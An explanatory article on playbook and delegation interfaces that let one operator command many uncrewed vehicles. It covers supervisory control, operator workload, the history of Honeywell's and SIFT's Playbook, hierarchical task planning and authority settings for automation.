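# Playbook and Delegation Interfaces for Commanding Many Automated Vehicles

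## From steering one vehicle to supervising many

A playbook interface lets one person direct several uncrewed vehicles, such as drones, ground robots or boats, by calling plays, which are named tasks that designers have defined in advance. The operator picks a play, such as "search this area", and fills in the details that matter, and software works out which vehicle does what. The playbook is the set of plays, together with the screens and planning software for calling and adjusting them. The name comes from team sports, where a quarterback can direct a whole team with a few words because every player has learned the same plays.

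Calling a play is a form of delegation, which means giving a subordinate a task along with some authority to decide how to do it. Most of the founding research on delegating to machines came from American military work on uncrewed aircraft from the late 1990s onward. The subject is part of human factors, the study of how the design of equipment affects the people who use it.

### Supervisory control

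A person flying a drone by joystick has to correct its course continuously. Under supervisory control, a computer makes those corrections while the person gives instructions, watches, and steps in when something goes wrong. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, uses the engineer Thomas Sheridan's list of five supervisory roles: planning, teaching the computer what to do, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the result. In a search, the operator decides where to look, instructs the vehicles, watches the map and camera feeds, redirects a drone that has missed a patch, and remembers the gap next time. How much the operator has to monitor and correct depends on the quality of the plan and the instructions, so the interface for giving orders also affects the operator's work after the orders are sent.

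The push for one person to supervise many vehicles came from staffing demands. Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002), in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams*, wrote that each uncrewed aircraft then flying over Afghanistan reportedly took four or five people to control, all fully occupied. The military hoped to have one person control several aircraft instead, perhaps while flying another. Miller and colleagues judged that no one had enough attention to control several vehicles at once continuously by joystick.

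An autopilot in every vehicle removes the joystick. It does not remove the need to tell every vehicle where to go.

### How the operator's effort grows

In *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, Sycara and Lewis rate ways of commanding robots by how the operator's effort grows with the number of robots, n, much as computer scientists rate an algorithm by how its running time grows with the size of the problem. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), an account of a military swarm system, credits this idea of "command complexity" to a 2006 paper by Lewis, Wang and Scerri.

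An operator draws a search area on a map once, whether 3 robots or 30 will search it. In computer science notation, the effort is O(1), or constant. Waypoints, the points a vehicle must travel to, have to be set separately for each vehicle, so the effort is O(n), or proportional to the number of vehicles. Coordinating waypoints so that several vehicles attack at the same moment takes effort that grows faster than the number of vehicles, which Sycara and Lewis write as O(>n). Their simplest example is two robots pushing a box. When one robot pushes its corner, the box turns, so the operator has to straighten it with the other robot and then return to the first.

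Suppose, for illustration, that outlining an area takes five clicks, routing one vehicle also takes five, and synchronizing arrivals requires a route for each vehicle plus one timing check for each pair. The amount of work these three tasks require then diverges quickly as vehicles are added.

| Command (illustration only) | Operator actions | 4 vehicles | 12 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline one search area | 5 | 5 | 5 |
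| Set a route for each vehicle | 5n | 20 | 60 |
| Set routes that arrive together | 5n + n(n − 1)/2 | 26 | 126 |

At three seconds per action, commanding 12 vehicles takes 15 seconds in the first case, three minutes in the second, and a little over six minutes in the third. The pairwise checks may understate the effort. Sycara and Lewis set no upper limit on the effort that interdependent vehicles can require, because each correction can make others necessary.

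The operator's work continues after the first order. Sycara and Lewis describe a standard model in which the operator attends to a robot for an interaction time, IT, and the robot then works acceptably on its own for a neglect time, NT, before it needs help again. While one robot runs unattended, the operator can serve NT/IT others, so one person can keep at most 1 + NT/IT robots going, a number known as fan-out. Better automation lengthens NT. Sharing a single command among several robots shortens IT per robot, and *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* attributes this gain to group commands. In data from real operators, performance per robot declines gradually as the team grows, without the sharp drop at the fan-out number that the formula suggests.

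*How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots* (Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment in which people searched for disaster victims with 4, 8 or 12 simulated robots, setting the robots' paths and aiming their cameras. Performance improved from 4 robots to 8 but fell at 12, while workload rose with each increase. Other participants did only part of this work, either exploring without looking for victims or operating the cameras while the robots followed preset paths.

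In *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2010) report that with 12 robots, people doing the full task found only half as many victims as people who only worked the cameras, though they explored about as much ground as people who only explored. Steering left them less time to look for victims. Wang and colleagues concluded that navigation was the best candidate for automation and that recognizing targets should stay with the human. This is a good argument for automated route planning, and plays are one form of it, but the finding doesn't show that plays are better than the alternatives.

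The number of vehicles a person can handle is also not fixed. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain in which operators could redirect up to 16 missiles in flight before performance dropped, and air traffic studies that put the limit near 17 aircraft. Other studies found lower limits, and in many cases people could supervise fewer vehicles when each one needed more manual work. A figure such as "eight to twelve robots" therefore applies to a person working with a particular kind of automation.

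Keeping the operator's effort constant as vehicles are added has drawbacks, too. Sycara and Lewis point out that vehicles under a single group command need substantial autonomy of their own, and that a group whose behavior the designers settled in advance is hard to direct toward anything else. They count Playbook among the systems that coordinate vehicles by assigning them roles, and add that the message traffic this requires makes such systems prohibitively slow when there are many robots.

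### The same search, ordered three ways

Take four drones and a missing truck somewhere in a valley.

Under waypoint control, the operator divides the valley into four strips by eye, plots a zigzag route for each drone, and sets heights to keep the drones apart. If one drone turns back with a fault, the operator redraws the other routes to cover its strip. Experimenters often call this "manual" control, though an autopilot flies the drones. Young and Kott (2016), in *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots*, call this method sequencing. They describe sequencing and the playbook as the two main approaches then emerging for one person in charge of a robot squad.

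With a play, the operator selects "search area", outlines the valley, and perhaps specifies a minimum height or reserves one drone for something else. Planning software then divides the ground, assigns the drones and draws the routes. The operator can also make some of these decisions directly. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, describes an operator who can order a whole task, order its parts one at a time, or specify single waypoints. Young and Kott likewise describe starting with a play and then retasking one robot when circumstances require it. An instruction's granularity is its level of detail, from a single waypoint to a whole mission.

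Under goal-level control, the operator asks only for the truck's location, and automation chooses whether to search the valley, watch the road out of it, or send a vehicle the operator had not considered. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* defines a goal as a desired state of the world, which the subordinate may reach by any available means. It defines a plan as a series of actions, which the subordinate must carry out whatever the outcome, or report that it cannot. The plays Miller built are plans in this sense. A "search area" play is complete once the drones have covered the area, whether or not they found the truck, so the operator must notice if searching the valley was the wrong idea. Full autonomy goes a step beyond goal-level control because automation chooses a course of action and carries it out without asking anyone.

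That last difference is one of permission, which is usually measured on Sheridan's ten-point scale of levels of automation. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. At level 10 the computer decides, acts and ignores the person. Miller objects that the scale describes how human and machine relate but little of what each of them is doing. The example of the drones in the valley supports his objection, because a single leg of a route and a search of the whole valley could both run at level 5, each waiting for the operator's approval, even though the operator hands over far more in the search.

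### Workload and situation awareness

Researchers comparing these ways of commanding usually measure how well the mission went and the operator's workload, meaning the mental demand of the job. They commonly measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. People fill it in after the task, so their ratings can miss a frantic half-minute in an otherwise calm quarter of an hour.

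Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control* (2019) describes the usual tradeoff, in which detailed control brings more workload and stress, while high-level control often leaves people bored and less aware of the situation, which makes it harder for them to take over.

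Lewis, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Process and performance in human-robot teams*, studied pairs of operators who together controlled 24 robots. Automatic path planning produced better results than waypoint control, but measures of how the operators worked suggested that it might weaken their situation awareness. The finding is tentative, but it is a reason to distrust any comparison that reports only mission scores and workload.

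Giving fewer commands may also save less effort than the command counts suggest. *Providing Appropriate Situation Awareness within a Mixed-Initiative Control System* (Whitlow, Dorneich and colleagues, 2002) cites earlier research in which building and updating situation awareness took up most of the workload in multitasking jobs. An operator who has sent out 12 vehicles with one command must still find out what all 12 are doing. Unless the display helps, keeping track of them will use up some of the effort saved on commands.

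### Where the playbook came from

The idea was published before the name "playbook" was settled. In *A High-Level "Tasking" Interface for Uninhabited Combat Air Vehicles*, Miller, Pelican and Goldman (1999) proposed an interface for giving such aircraft tasks. In 2000 they published a paper on "tasking interfaces", subtitled "Keeping the Operator in Control". Honeywell, the aerospace and controls company, funded the first formulation of the playbook concept and an early prototype through an internal grant. In the prototype, a mission leader on the ground planned a flight of combat drones before takeoff.

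The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) then funded a program called Mixed-Initiative Control of Automata teams, which aimed to show one person controlling five or more uncrewed combat aircraft in a realistic simulation. Honeywell and a small Minneapolis firm, Smart Information Flow Technologies (SIFT), developed the playbook under this program. SIFT also held a separate DARPA small-business contract and came to use Playbook as the trade name of its own system. By the middle of the decade, Miller, who worked at SIFT, could list prototypes for combat aircraft, small ground robots and a robot game called RoboFlag, and for mixed teams of vehicles that an operator would direct in real time.

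Researchers built delegation interfaces faster than they tested them. In 2002 Miller and colleagues expected delegation to improve situation awareness, balance workload and raise the combined performance of human and machine. They acknowledged that they did not yet have a simulation rich enough to test any of these expectations with human operators.

The same need has since appeared in plans for much larger forces. In *Mosaic Warfare*, a DARPA-sponsored study, Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020) propose replacing some large multi-purpose units with many small ones under "human command and machine control." A commander assigns tasks through a computer interface, and software proposes which of the units in communication should carry them out, and how. This division of labor requires something very like a playbook, with tasks that a commander can name in a few words and that software can expand into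 orders for particular vehicles.

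## What a play is and how software carries it out

Software can expand a few words into orders only if someone has first written down what those words cover. Playbook designers modeled this process on how people delegate to one another. In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller sets six requirements. The supervisor keeps responsibility for the outcome and the authority that goes with it, and can give detailed or loose instructions as the situation demands. The subordinate must know enough about the work to fill in whatever the supervisor leaves out. The supervisor must know what the subordinate can't do, and either avoid asking for it or give more detailed instructions. Both need a common language for tasks, goals and limits. Finally, each act of delegation gives the subordinate authority to decide some things alone, and the broader that authority, the less work is left for the supervisor.

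Miller concedes that delegating to a poorly trained subordinate can create more work than it saves. Much of the engineering behind a playbook goes into the common language, because a supervisor and a subordinate who attach different meanings to "search" will misunderstand each other, however capable they are.

### Five kinds of instruction

The language has to express five kinds of instruction, each giving the subordinate a different duty. The examples below come from an imaginary search for a missing boat.

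| Instruction | The subordinate's duty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A goal, meaning a state of the world to bring about | Achieve it by any available means, or report that this is impossible | "Find the boat." |
| A plan, meaning a series of actions | Carry out the actions whatever they achieve, or report that this is impossible | "Search the bay, then the river mouth." |
| Things to avoid | Avoid them if possible, and report if not | "Stay out of the airport's airspace." |
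| Things to include, which Miller calls stipulations | Do or achieve them if possible, and report if not | "Use the aircraft with the infrared camera." |
| A policy, meaning a statement of priorities | Choose whatever scores best under the policy | "Speed matters more than fuel." |

A supervisor can combine these, for instance by ordering a search of the bay that uses the infrared aircraft and avoids the airport. A subordinate who can't comply with an instruction of the first four kinds must report it. This doesn't apply to a policy, which only ranks outcomes as better or worse.

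Policies are useful when the supervisor has to give instructions long before knowing what will happen. Miller describes a system for allocating communications bandwidth on a battlefield, in which a commander assigned importance values to types of request. Weather information might get 0.2 in general, but 0.8 if it was requested from a certain satellite for a reconnaissance task on behalf of a certain division. The software compared each incoming request with the commander's rules, usually starting with the most specific, and used the value from the first rule that matched. It could also combine that value with one set by the commander's superior, for example by treating the superior's figure as a ceiling.

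### What counts as a play

A play joins a short name to a goal and a limited range of ways to reach it. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, illustrates this with the "Hail Mary" pass in American football, in which many players run as far down the field as they can and the quarterback throws the ball to one of them. The number of runners, their paths, the timing of the throw and the choice of receiver can all vary within the play. Running with the ball is not a Hail Mary, even if it gains plenty of ground, because the play covers only passes.

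If the captain only calls the play, the players can do whatever they think best within it. The captain can also narrow their choices by telling four players which routes to run, or build a new play from it, such as a faked pass followed by a run. In each case, the players rely on unstated assumptions, such as the rule against shooting the other team.

Plays resemble several other ways of packaging instructions, including the macro, or script, which repeats a stored series of commands. A macro for inspecting a bridge might send drone 2 to the same four points every time, and it fails if drone 2 is in the repair shop. An "inspect bridge" play does not specify the drone or route, so planning software can send drone 3 by a different route. Programmers can add branches to a script to handle such cases, and with enough branches the difference becomes one of degree. But a script can follow only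 the branches someone wrote, whereas a planner can combine methods in sequences no one listed and check that the resulting plan fits the available fuel and time.

A single automated behavior, such as holding an altitude or circling a point, is usually only part of a play. In *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution*, Filippone, Pettinari and Pelliccione (2026) define a skill as an action that a robot's software can already execute. A task coordinates several skills, and a mission coordinates several tasks. In these terms, a play can be a task or a whole mission.

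Unlike a goal, a play specifies at least part of the method. *Coordinated Deployment of Multiple, Heterogeneous Robots* (Simmons, Apfelbaum and colleagues, 2000) describes three plays that ground robots used to take up positions in a building they had already mapped. In a "group" deployment, all the robots travel to the nearest position, one stays there, and the rest move on to the next. In a "wave", one robot takes the first position, then advances to the second as another moves up behind it, and so on. In a "leap-frog", each new robot travels past those already in place. All three can end with the same robots in the same positions, so a goal that specified only the final positions would not distinguish them. The choice matters to a soldier because it determines how many robots move at once and which one enters an unguarded corridor first.

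A fixed mission plan is the other extreme, with every choice made in advance. Miller and colleagues show that this is absurd if taken literally, because the plan would have to include details such as a wing flap setting of 3.17 degrees at a particular hundredth of a second, when the need for that setting arises only a fraction of a second beforehand. They note that the only practical examples of completely specified missions are records of missions already flown.

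### From the operator's call to the vehicle

In the architecture that Miller and colleagues describe, an instruction passes through four pieces of software. The operator calls a play on the user interface. A planner, which they call the Mission Analysis Component, checks whether the vehicles can carry it out and fills in the missing details. An event handler adjusts the plan as the vehicles execute it and sends instructions to ordinary control software, which moves the vehicles and their sensors. The interface and the planner share a task model, a structured description of what the vehicles can do.

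Miller and Parasuraman (2007) argue in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* that delegation requires a shared model of this kind, arranged as a hierarchy. The model for combat aircraft has "perform mission" at the top and three types of mission below it. One type, ground attack, must include a flight in, an attack on the target and a flight out. It may also include suppressing the enemy's air defenses by one of three methods: artillery support, a decoy or an additional attack. The model also records the order of tasks. Takeoff comes first in the flight in, and if the aircraft assemble in the air, they do so before flying to the objective.

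This model lists the tasks that the machines perform, rather than the human tasks that human factors specialists normally analyze, because the operator needs to talk about the machines' tasks. Before a mission, it contains every option, much as a pilot before a briefing knows what a ground attack involves but not whether today's mission includes one. The operator makes the model specific by selecting tasks and filling in their parameters, such as the location of an objective. The result is nearly always partial, but it becomes executable once it contains enough detail for the software to do the rest. The amount of detail required depends on the planner. For example, some route planners may need the operator to supply waypoints. Miller and colleagues often required the human to name the target even where software might have been able to choose one.

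The lowest level in the hierarchy at which an operator can or would want to give orders, perhaps "move to position", may be much higher than the level at which existing software can take over, such as controlling flaps and fuel injectors. The planner and the event handler have to connect the two levels. Different people can use the same task model at different levels. A senior officer with many aircraft might be allowed to work only near the top, while a captain might check even the smallest tasks. A pilot who is busy flying can call "reconnoiter", name an area, and leave the uncrewed wingman to choose its path and speed.

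As the operator builds a plan, the planner keeps checking whether the vehicles could still complete it with the resources they have. It can gray out options that earlier choices have ruled out. If the operator hands over a half-finished plan, the planner must either keep everything the operator specified or report why it can't. Diagrams of the architecture label its output "provably correct plans", but the proof covers only the limits the designers put in the model. An aircraft could still come down short of its base if the model leaves out a headwind.

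### Planning an Airfield Denial mission

In Honeywell's prototype for planning combat drone missions, the top half of the screen displayed the plan so far. The bottom half had a list of available aircraft, a space for those already chosen, and a terrain map.

The mission leader first picked one of three plays, in this case "Airfield Denial", a mission to stop an enemy from using an airfield. This choice gave the planner an outline from the task model, which required a flight in, an attack and a flight out, and allowed an attack on air defenses before or during the main attack. The leader still had to set a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, selecting each from a menu and then clicking on the map. Because the menu choice came first, the software could record a click as, for example, a rendezvous point rather than just a pair of coordinates.

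At this stage the leader could press "Finish Plan" and let the planner choose the aircraft and everything else. Miller and colleagues report that a workable plan for several aircraft took as few as five selections, which matches one choice of play plus the four required points. This count leaves out the time the leader spends reading the finished plan and deciding whether to trust it.

A leader who wanted more control could open "Ingress", the interface's name for the flight in, and see a template with the choices still blank. The aircraft could fly in formation or dispersed. Either way, they had to take off and then fly to one or more locations, and the leader could limit their altitude on takeoff or set particular waypoints. The planner generated the menus at each level and listed only the options that were still feasible. The leader could continue down to the smallest tasks available,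 or stop at any level and leave the rest to the planner.

If the leader picked a target the aircraft lacked the fuel to reach, the planner reported that no workable plan existed within the limits set. The leader could then change a choice, for example by picking a nearer target. Requests can also conflict even when each is feasible alone. In a test of *HECTOR* (2026), a system for supervising robot fleets, the operator asked for one task to get higher priority and for ten robots of a certain type to go to another task. The software displayed the conflict and prompted the operator to choose between the requests, and the operator chose the first.

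The Airfield Denial prototype accepted only two of Miller's five kinds of instruction. The mission the leader chose gave the planner a plan to follow, and the four points were things to include. The leader could not ask for a goal, such as destroying the airfield, because the task model listed actions without stating their purposes. Miller expected that adding goals would require a model with both actions and purposes, and matching changes to the interface and planner. Things to avoid looked easier to add. Miller and colleagues had listed the ability to prohibit tasks and resources as an interface requirement in 2002, but three years later, in *Delegation Architectures*, Miller still described it as a future addition. Policy existed only in separate systems, such as the one for bandwidth, and no one had yet combined it with a playbook.

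Operators also could not create new top-level plays, though the design allowed for it. Using plays in flight raised further problems. A planner that starts every plan with takeoff will produce one that makes no sense for an aircraft already circling. Miller called this a current challenge for real-time playbooks.

### Breaking a search into actions

The planner mainly uses hierarchical task network planning, which breaks tasks into smaller tasks until only executable actions remain. *HDDL* (2019) sets out a language for describing such problems. Like a play's label, a compound task in this language is just a name that points to one or more predefined networks of subtasks.

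A method is one way of breaking down a task. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha, 2026) uses a standard textbook definition, in which a method has a name with parameters, a task it applies to, preconditions, and a sequence of subtasks. A planning problem consists of the available actions and methods (Σ), a starting state (s₀), and a list of tasks (T). The solution is a sequence of actions, ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩.

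Suppose three aircraft have to search a marsh that one aircraft could sweep in 90 minutes. Aircraft 1 and 2 are on the ground with fuel for 60 minutes each. Aircraft 3 is already flying and has 35 minutes left. The marsh is five minutes away for all of them. Designers might write the play like this:

```
TASK search(area, team)
  METHOD equal_strips
    needs:    at least two aircraft in team
    subtasks: cover(aircraft, strip) for each aircraft
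  METHOD strips_sized_by_fuel
    needs:    team's fuel >= sweeping time + travel time
    subtasks: cover(aircraft, strip) for each aircraft

TASK cover(aircraft, strip)
  METHOD from_ground
    needs:    aircraft is on the ground
    subtasks: take_off, fly_to(strip), sweep(strip), return
  METHOD from_air
    needs:    aircraft is flying
    subtasks: fly_to(strip), sweep(strip), return

ACTION sweep(strip)
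    needs:    enough fuel to sweep the strip and fly home
```

A simple planner takes the tasks in order and backs up when it reaches a dead end:

```
plan(tasks, state):
  if no tasks remain: return an empty plan
  take the first task
  if it is an action:
    if its needs are not met: return FAIL
    later = plan(remaining tasks, state after the action)
    return FAIL if later is FAIL, otherwise action + later
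  for each method whose needs are met:
    result = plan(method's subtasks + remaining tasks, state)
    if result is not FAIL: return result
  return FAIL
```

The planner tries equal strips first, at 30 minutes of sweeping per aircraft. Aircraft 1 and 2 can do this. Aircraft 3 would arrive with 30 minutes of fuel and need 35 to sweep its strip and get home, so the method fails. The planner backtracks and sizes the strips by fuel, giving, for example, 35 minutes of sweeping each to aircraft 1 and 2 and 20 to aircraft 3. It then chooses a method for each strip. Aircraft 3 is already flying, so its part of the plan leaves out takeoff, which is one way to avoid the problem Miller raised. The operator named a play and an area, and the finished plan has 11 actions.

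Now suppose the operator adds that aircraft 2 must stay in reserve. The other two have 95 minutes of fuel in total, but the search needs 110, including travel, so both methods fail. The simple planner finds this by trying each method. Miller and colleagues' planner also used constraint propagation, in which software works out the consequences of limits such as fuel and deadlines as the operator adds them. It could reject the request by comparing the fuel totals, before planning any routes.

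The pseudocode puts every step in one sequence, though the three aircraft will fly at the same time. A planner for several vehicles leaves their tasks unordered except where one depends on another. Miller and colleagues found start and end times particularly hard to set in advance, especially for small tasks. *A Beacon Based Solution for Autonomous UUVs GNSS-Denied Stealthy Navigation* (2026), which uses hierarchical planning for uncrewed underwater vehicles, notes that there is still no widely accepted standard language for such plans when they include time limits.

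A task whose methods lead back to the same task can make a planner run forever. According to *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024), software can always determine whether a plan exists if every task breaks down to a finite depth, or if the tasks in every network are in a complete order. Playbook designers can meet the first condition by ensuring that no task contains itself. The answer may still take a long time to compute.

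The harder limit is that the planner can produce only what its methods allow. If no one has written a method for searching in fog, the planner cannot plan such a search, even if the aircraft could carry it out. Simmons and colleagues accepted this limit because they judged that a soldier in a hurry needs to adapt familiar plans quickly and has little use for software that solves puzzles. Rizzo and colleagues describe an experimental planner, ChatHTN, that queries ChatGPT for a way to break down a task when no method suits the situation. This would fill gaps but somewhat weaken the shared definition of the play, since the operator has never seen the new method and may not regard it as an instance of the play.

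Designers can also describe a mission as a state machine, which moves between states when events occur, or as a behavior tree, which software rechecks many times a second to decide what the robot should do. Filippone and colleagues use each notation to describe a mission in which a robot finds a ball, approaches it if it is too far away, grasps it, and puts it somewhere. All the notations can express the choice of whether to approach. The behavior tree and the state machine make that choice while the robot is moving. A task network planner typically makes it beforehand, so it can check whether there is enough fuel for the whole mission, but unexpected events can disrupt the plan. The Playbook architecture therefore puts a reactive event handler after the planner. Filippone and colleagues found no standard notation for robot missions, so a play written for one system will not usually run on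 another.

### When the plan meets the ground

Simmons and colleagues connected a playbook interface and a planner called MACBeth to real robots. A user picked a deployment play, marked the positions on a map, and then pressed "Execute", or "Tailor" to add constraints first. If the user had not specified which robot should go where, MACBeth got the time and length of every robot's route to every position from a route planner and chose the most efficient assignment. Its model of the routes contained only these times and lengths, not their shapes.

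The deployment plays treated each robot as a point, so a group deployment sent several robots to the same spot at once. Collision avoidance would have kept them from hitting each other, but they would have wasted time maneuvering for space. The team therefore added corrections in the executive, the layer that started each task and kept the robots synchronized. The executive spread the robots out along a line and held each one back until the one in front was far enough ahead. During a leap-frog deployment in a narrow corridor, robots already in position moved aside as another approached and then returned. Wave deployment needed no correction. The corrections did not appear in the play that the user called, and the user didn't need to know about them unless a robot moved out of a doorway it was supposed to be guarding.

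MACBeth sent the executive the whole hierarchy of tasks, not just the final list of actions. The executive could then cancel an entire branch with one command and report progress in terms of the play. It could also fill in some details itself, so the boundary between planning and execution could vary from task to task.

Rizzo and colleagues describe a more recent way to handle surprises during execution. Their planner specifies the expected results of each action, and the software compares them with what happens. In their simulated sea rescue, waves can knock survivors off the boat. If the boat reaches base with fewer people than expected, the software sets a new goal of returning to the last area searched. Each goal also has a test for success and a test for impossibility, so the boat can abandon a task that has become pointless or is already done. The Airfield Denial prototype had no such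 tests, so the person watching had to notice when a task should be abandoned.

### When software calls the play

A robot soccer match moves too fast for a person to call plays. *Plays as Effective Multiagent Plans* (Bowling, Browning and Veloso, 2004) describes how software chose plays for the CMDragons, a team of five small robots. The design is known as skills, tactics and plays, or STP. Skills are low-level actions. A tactic is everything one robot does to achieve an aim, such as getting into position to deflect a pass into the goal. A play coordinates the tactics of the whole team.

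Each play specifies when the software may use it and when to stop. For example, "Two Attackers, Pass from Corner" applies only when the team is attacking and the ball is in one of the opponent's corners, and it stops when the team is no longer attacking. A time limit ends any play that isn't making progress. Plays in this system end with one of four results: succeeded, completed, aborted or failed. These results replace the list of expected effects that an action in a conventional planner has, because the other team makes effects too hard to predict.

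The rest of the play consists of four roles, one for each robot except the goalkeeper, and each role is a list of tactics. In the corner play, the first robot passes and then marks the opponent who was closest to the ball. The third gets into position, receives the pass and shoots. When the robot handling the ball finishes its tactic, every role moves to the next tactic on its list, if it has one, which keeps the passer and the receiver coordinated. The software gives the first role to the most suitable robot, the second role to the best of those left, and so on, and it can swap robots between roles during the play. Any robot that has a quick, promising shot takes it, regardless of its role.

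This kind of play is closer to a script than an Airfield Denial plan is, because each role lists its tactics in order and no planner checks whether the play will work. The play leaves open which robot fills each role and how each robot performs its tactics. People still write the plays. The CMDragons team usually had around 15 and changed some between games. On rare occasions, it rewrote and tested the whole set within a few hours.

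To choose a play, the software gives each one a weight, w, and picks at random among those that apply, in proportion to their weights. When a play ends, its weight changes according to the result. Success multiplies it by 3/2 and failure by 2/3, while completion and abortion have the milder multipliers 11/10 and 10/11. The software raises the multiplier, m, to the power 1/P, where P was the play's chance of selection:

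new weight = old weight × m^(1/P)

The exponent compensates for the fact that the software sees results only for plays it has tried. A play with few chances to prove itself gets more credit, or more blame, for each one. The software then rescales the weights of the plays that applied so that their total stays the same. Bowling and colleagues give this example, in which "Offense 2" scores a goal:

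| Play | Starting weight | Applies? | Chance of selection | Weight after the goal | Weight after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offense 1 | 1 | Yes | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Offense 2 | 1 | Yes | 0.5 | 2.25 | 1.38 |
| Corner | 1 | No | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If all three plays apply next time, "Offense 2" has a 46 percent chance of selection, and "Corner" still has a 33 percent chance, the same as before the goal. Without the rescaling, a play meant for rare situations would become less likely to be selected each time another play succeeded in a situation where the rare play didn't apply.

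The rule adapts an algorithm from the theory of repeated gambling. Over enough rounds, algorithms of this family are guaranteed to do about as well on average as if they had known the best choice from the start. A soccer match is short, so the team chose large multipliers to make the weights change within a game. Software that advised a search operator this way would have even less to learn from, because the operator might call only a few plays in an afternoon and none would have a result as clear as a goal.

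Large multipliers also let a single result change the selection sharply. If a play with a 10 percent chance of selection scores once, its weight grows by a factor of about 58, and its chance of selection next time, among the same plays, rises to more than 86 percent. Something similar happened at the 2003 RoboCup robot soccer championship, in a match that the CMDragons won 10–0. One attacking play brought three goals and came to dominate the selection. Late in the half, a rarely chosen play scored once and then dominated for the rest of the game. Bowling and colleagues considered it the better play because it carried less risk of sending the ball out of bounds, but they could not tell whether the opponents had changed their tactics or the play had been unlucky earlier.

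## Adjusting how much is handed over, and who decides

The robot soccer software chose its own plays and ran them without human approval. A person directing drones might accept that for a routine flight but want a chance to object before a drone crosses a border, even if both happen in the same play. Designers therefore have to decide how finely the automation's role can be adjusted and whether the operator or the automation adjusts it.

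### Task, resources and permission

The granularity of an order, from a single waypoint to a whole mission, is only part of what it hands over. In *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, Miller describes delegation along three dimensions. Abstraction is how high the delegated task sits in the task hierarchy. An assistant told to get the boss to Los Angeles by Monday has a more abstract task than one told to book a nonstop flight through a particular website. Aggregation is how many vehicles, sensors or other resources go with the task. One assistant might control $5,000 of company credit and another only $100. Authority is how freely the subordinate may act without checking back. An assistant who simply hands over the tickets has more authority than one who must get every booking approved.

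A full description of delegation has four parts: the task, the authority to decide how to do it, the resources, and the authority to use them. For example, software might be free to use a company's own drone but need permission to borrow one from the battalion.

In Miller's account, automation increases when the task becomes more abstract, the resources grow, or the authority over either increases. This gives only a partial ordering. For example, searching a whole valley subject to approval is a more abstract task with less authority than flying one leg of a route freely, so there is no good reason to call either "more automated".

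In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published a refinement of Sheridan's ten-point scale that rates automation separately for four stages of work: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. Miller treats these stages as very coarse groups of tasks. With a task hierarchy, a designer can specify that automation decides where to point the sensors and reports its choices to the operator, which is more exact than rating the automation of information acquisition as "high".

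### One play, several kinds of authority

Miller proposes seven authority settings.

| Setting | What the subordinate may do | What the supervisor keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Plan and act without reporting | No part in the decisions |
| Inform | Plan and act, but report what it did | Knowledge of what happened, with no power to stop it |
| Override | Plan and act unless the supervisor steps in | The power to stop or change the plan |
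| Approval | Plan, then act once the supervisor agrees | The decision to go ahead |
| Recommend | Suggest plans | The choice of plan and of who carries it out |
| Monitor | Watch the supervisor's work and suggest improvements | All planning and action |
| None | Nothing | The whole task |

The override setting depends on timing. Miller notes that a supervisor may be unable to intervene quickly enough, and that intervening may make the system unstable.

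The settings can differ between subtasks of the same play. Miller's example is "Overfly target", in which an aircraft with a suitable sensor flies close enough to a target to take images of it. Miller suggests that a supervisor could grant a different level of authority for each of the play's four subtasks: approval authority for "Achieve Airborne", full authority for "Fly to Target" (a series of waypoints), recommend authority for "Photograph Target" and inform authority for "Destage", which ends the mission.

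When an operator called the play with these settings, the software would first propose an aircraft and takeoff, then wait for the operator to agree. It would then route the aircraft to the target without reporting anything. Over the target, the software would suggest ways to take the pictures, and the operator would choose one and decide whether to work the camera personally. The software would then end the mission and report what it had done. If the company's drone were in for repair, the software might also have to request the battalion's.

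Six usable settings for each of four subtasks give 6⁴, or 1,296, combinations for this one short play, before anyone sets the authority over resources. No operator could weigh them all, so most settings have to be defaults. Some defaults follow from what is feasible and others from policy. If no one can inspect individual flight control commands in time, automation must have full or inform authority over them. If rules of engagement require a human to approve every weapons release, automation can have approval authority at most in any play that includes one.

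This was a design proposal in 2005. In the existing Playbook prototypes, authority hardly varied, and the planner generally submitted its plans for approval before or during execution.

Later experiments suggest that mixed settings can confuse people. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a series of US Air Force simulations in which people assigned new imaging tasks to several aircraft and then rerouted them. The experimenters set the automation of each job to high or low, and people finished both jobs faster when the two levels matched. Matching levels also helped on several tasks in a busier version of the experiment. Ruff and Calhoun attribute this to mode errors, in which people act on a false belief about how the automation is set. The participants had not chosen the settings, and operators who choose their own might remember them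 better. However, Miller's configuration of "Overfly target" has four different settings in one play, while these experiments used two levels.

Automation can also influence a decision it has no permission to make. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, describe an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which people picked the most dangerous enemy unit on a simulated battlefield and chose a friendly unit to engage it. One aid only listed the possible pairings, with facts such as distances. The others ranked all the pairings, offered the best three, or named the best one. The person always made the final selection, so the aids that gave advice had roughly what Miller calls recommend authority.

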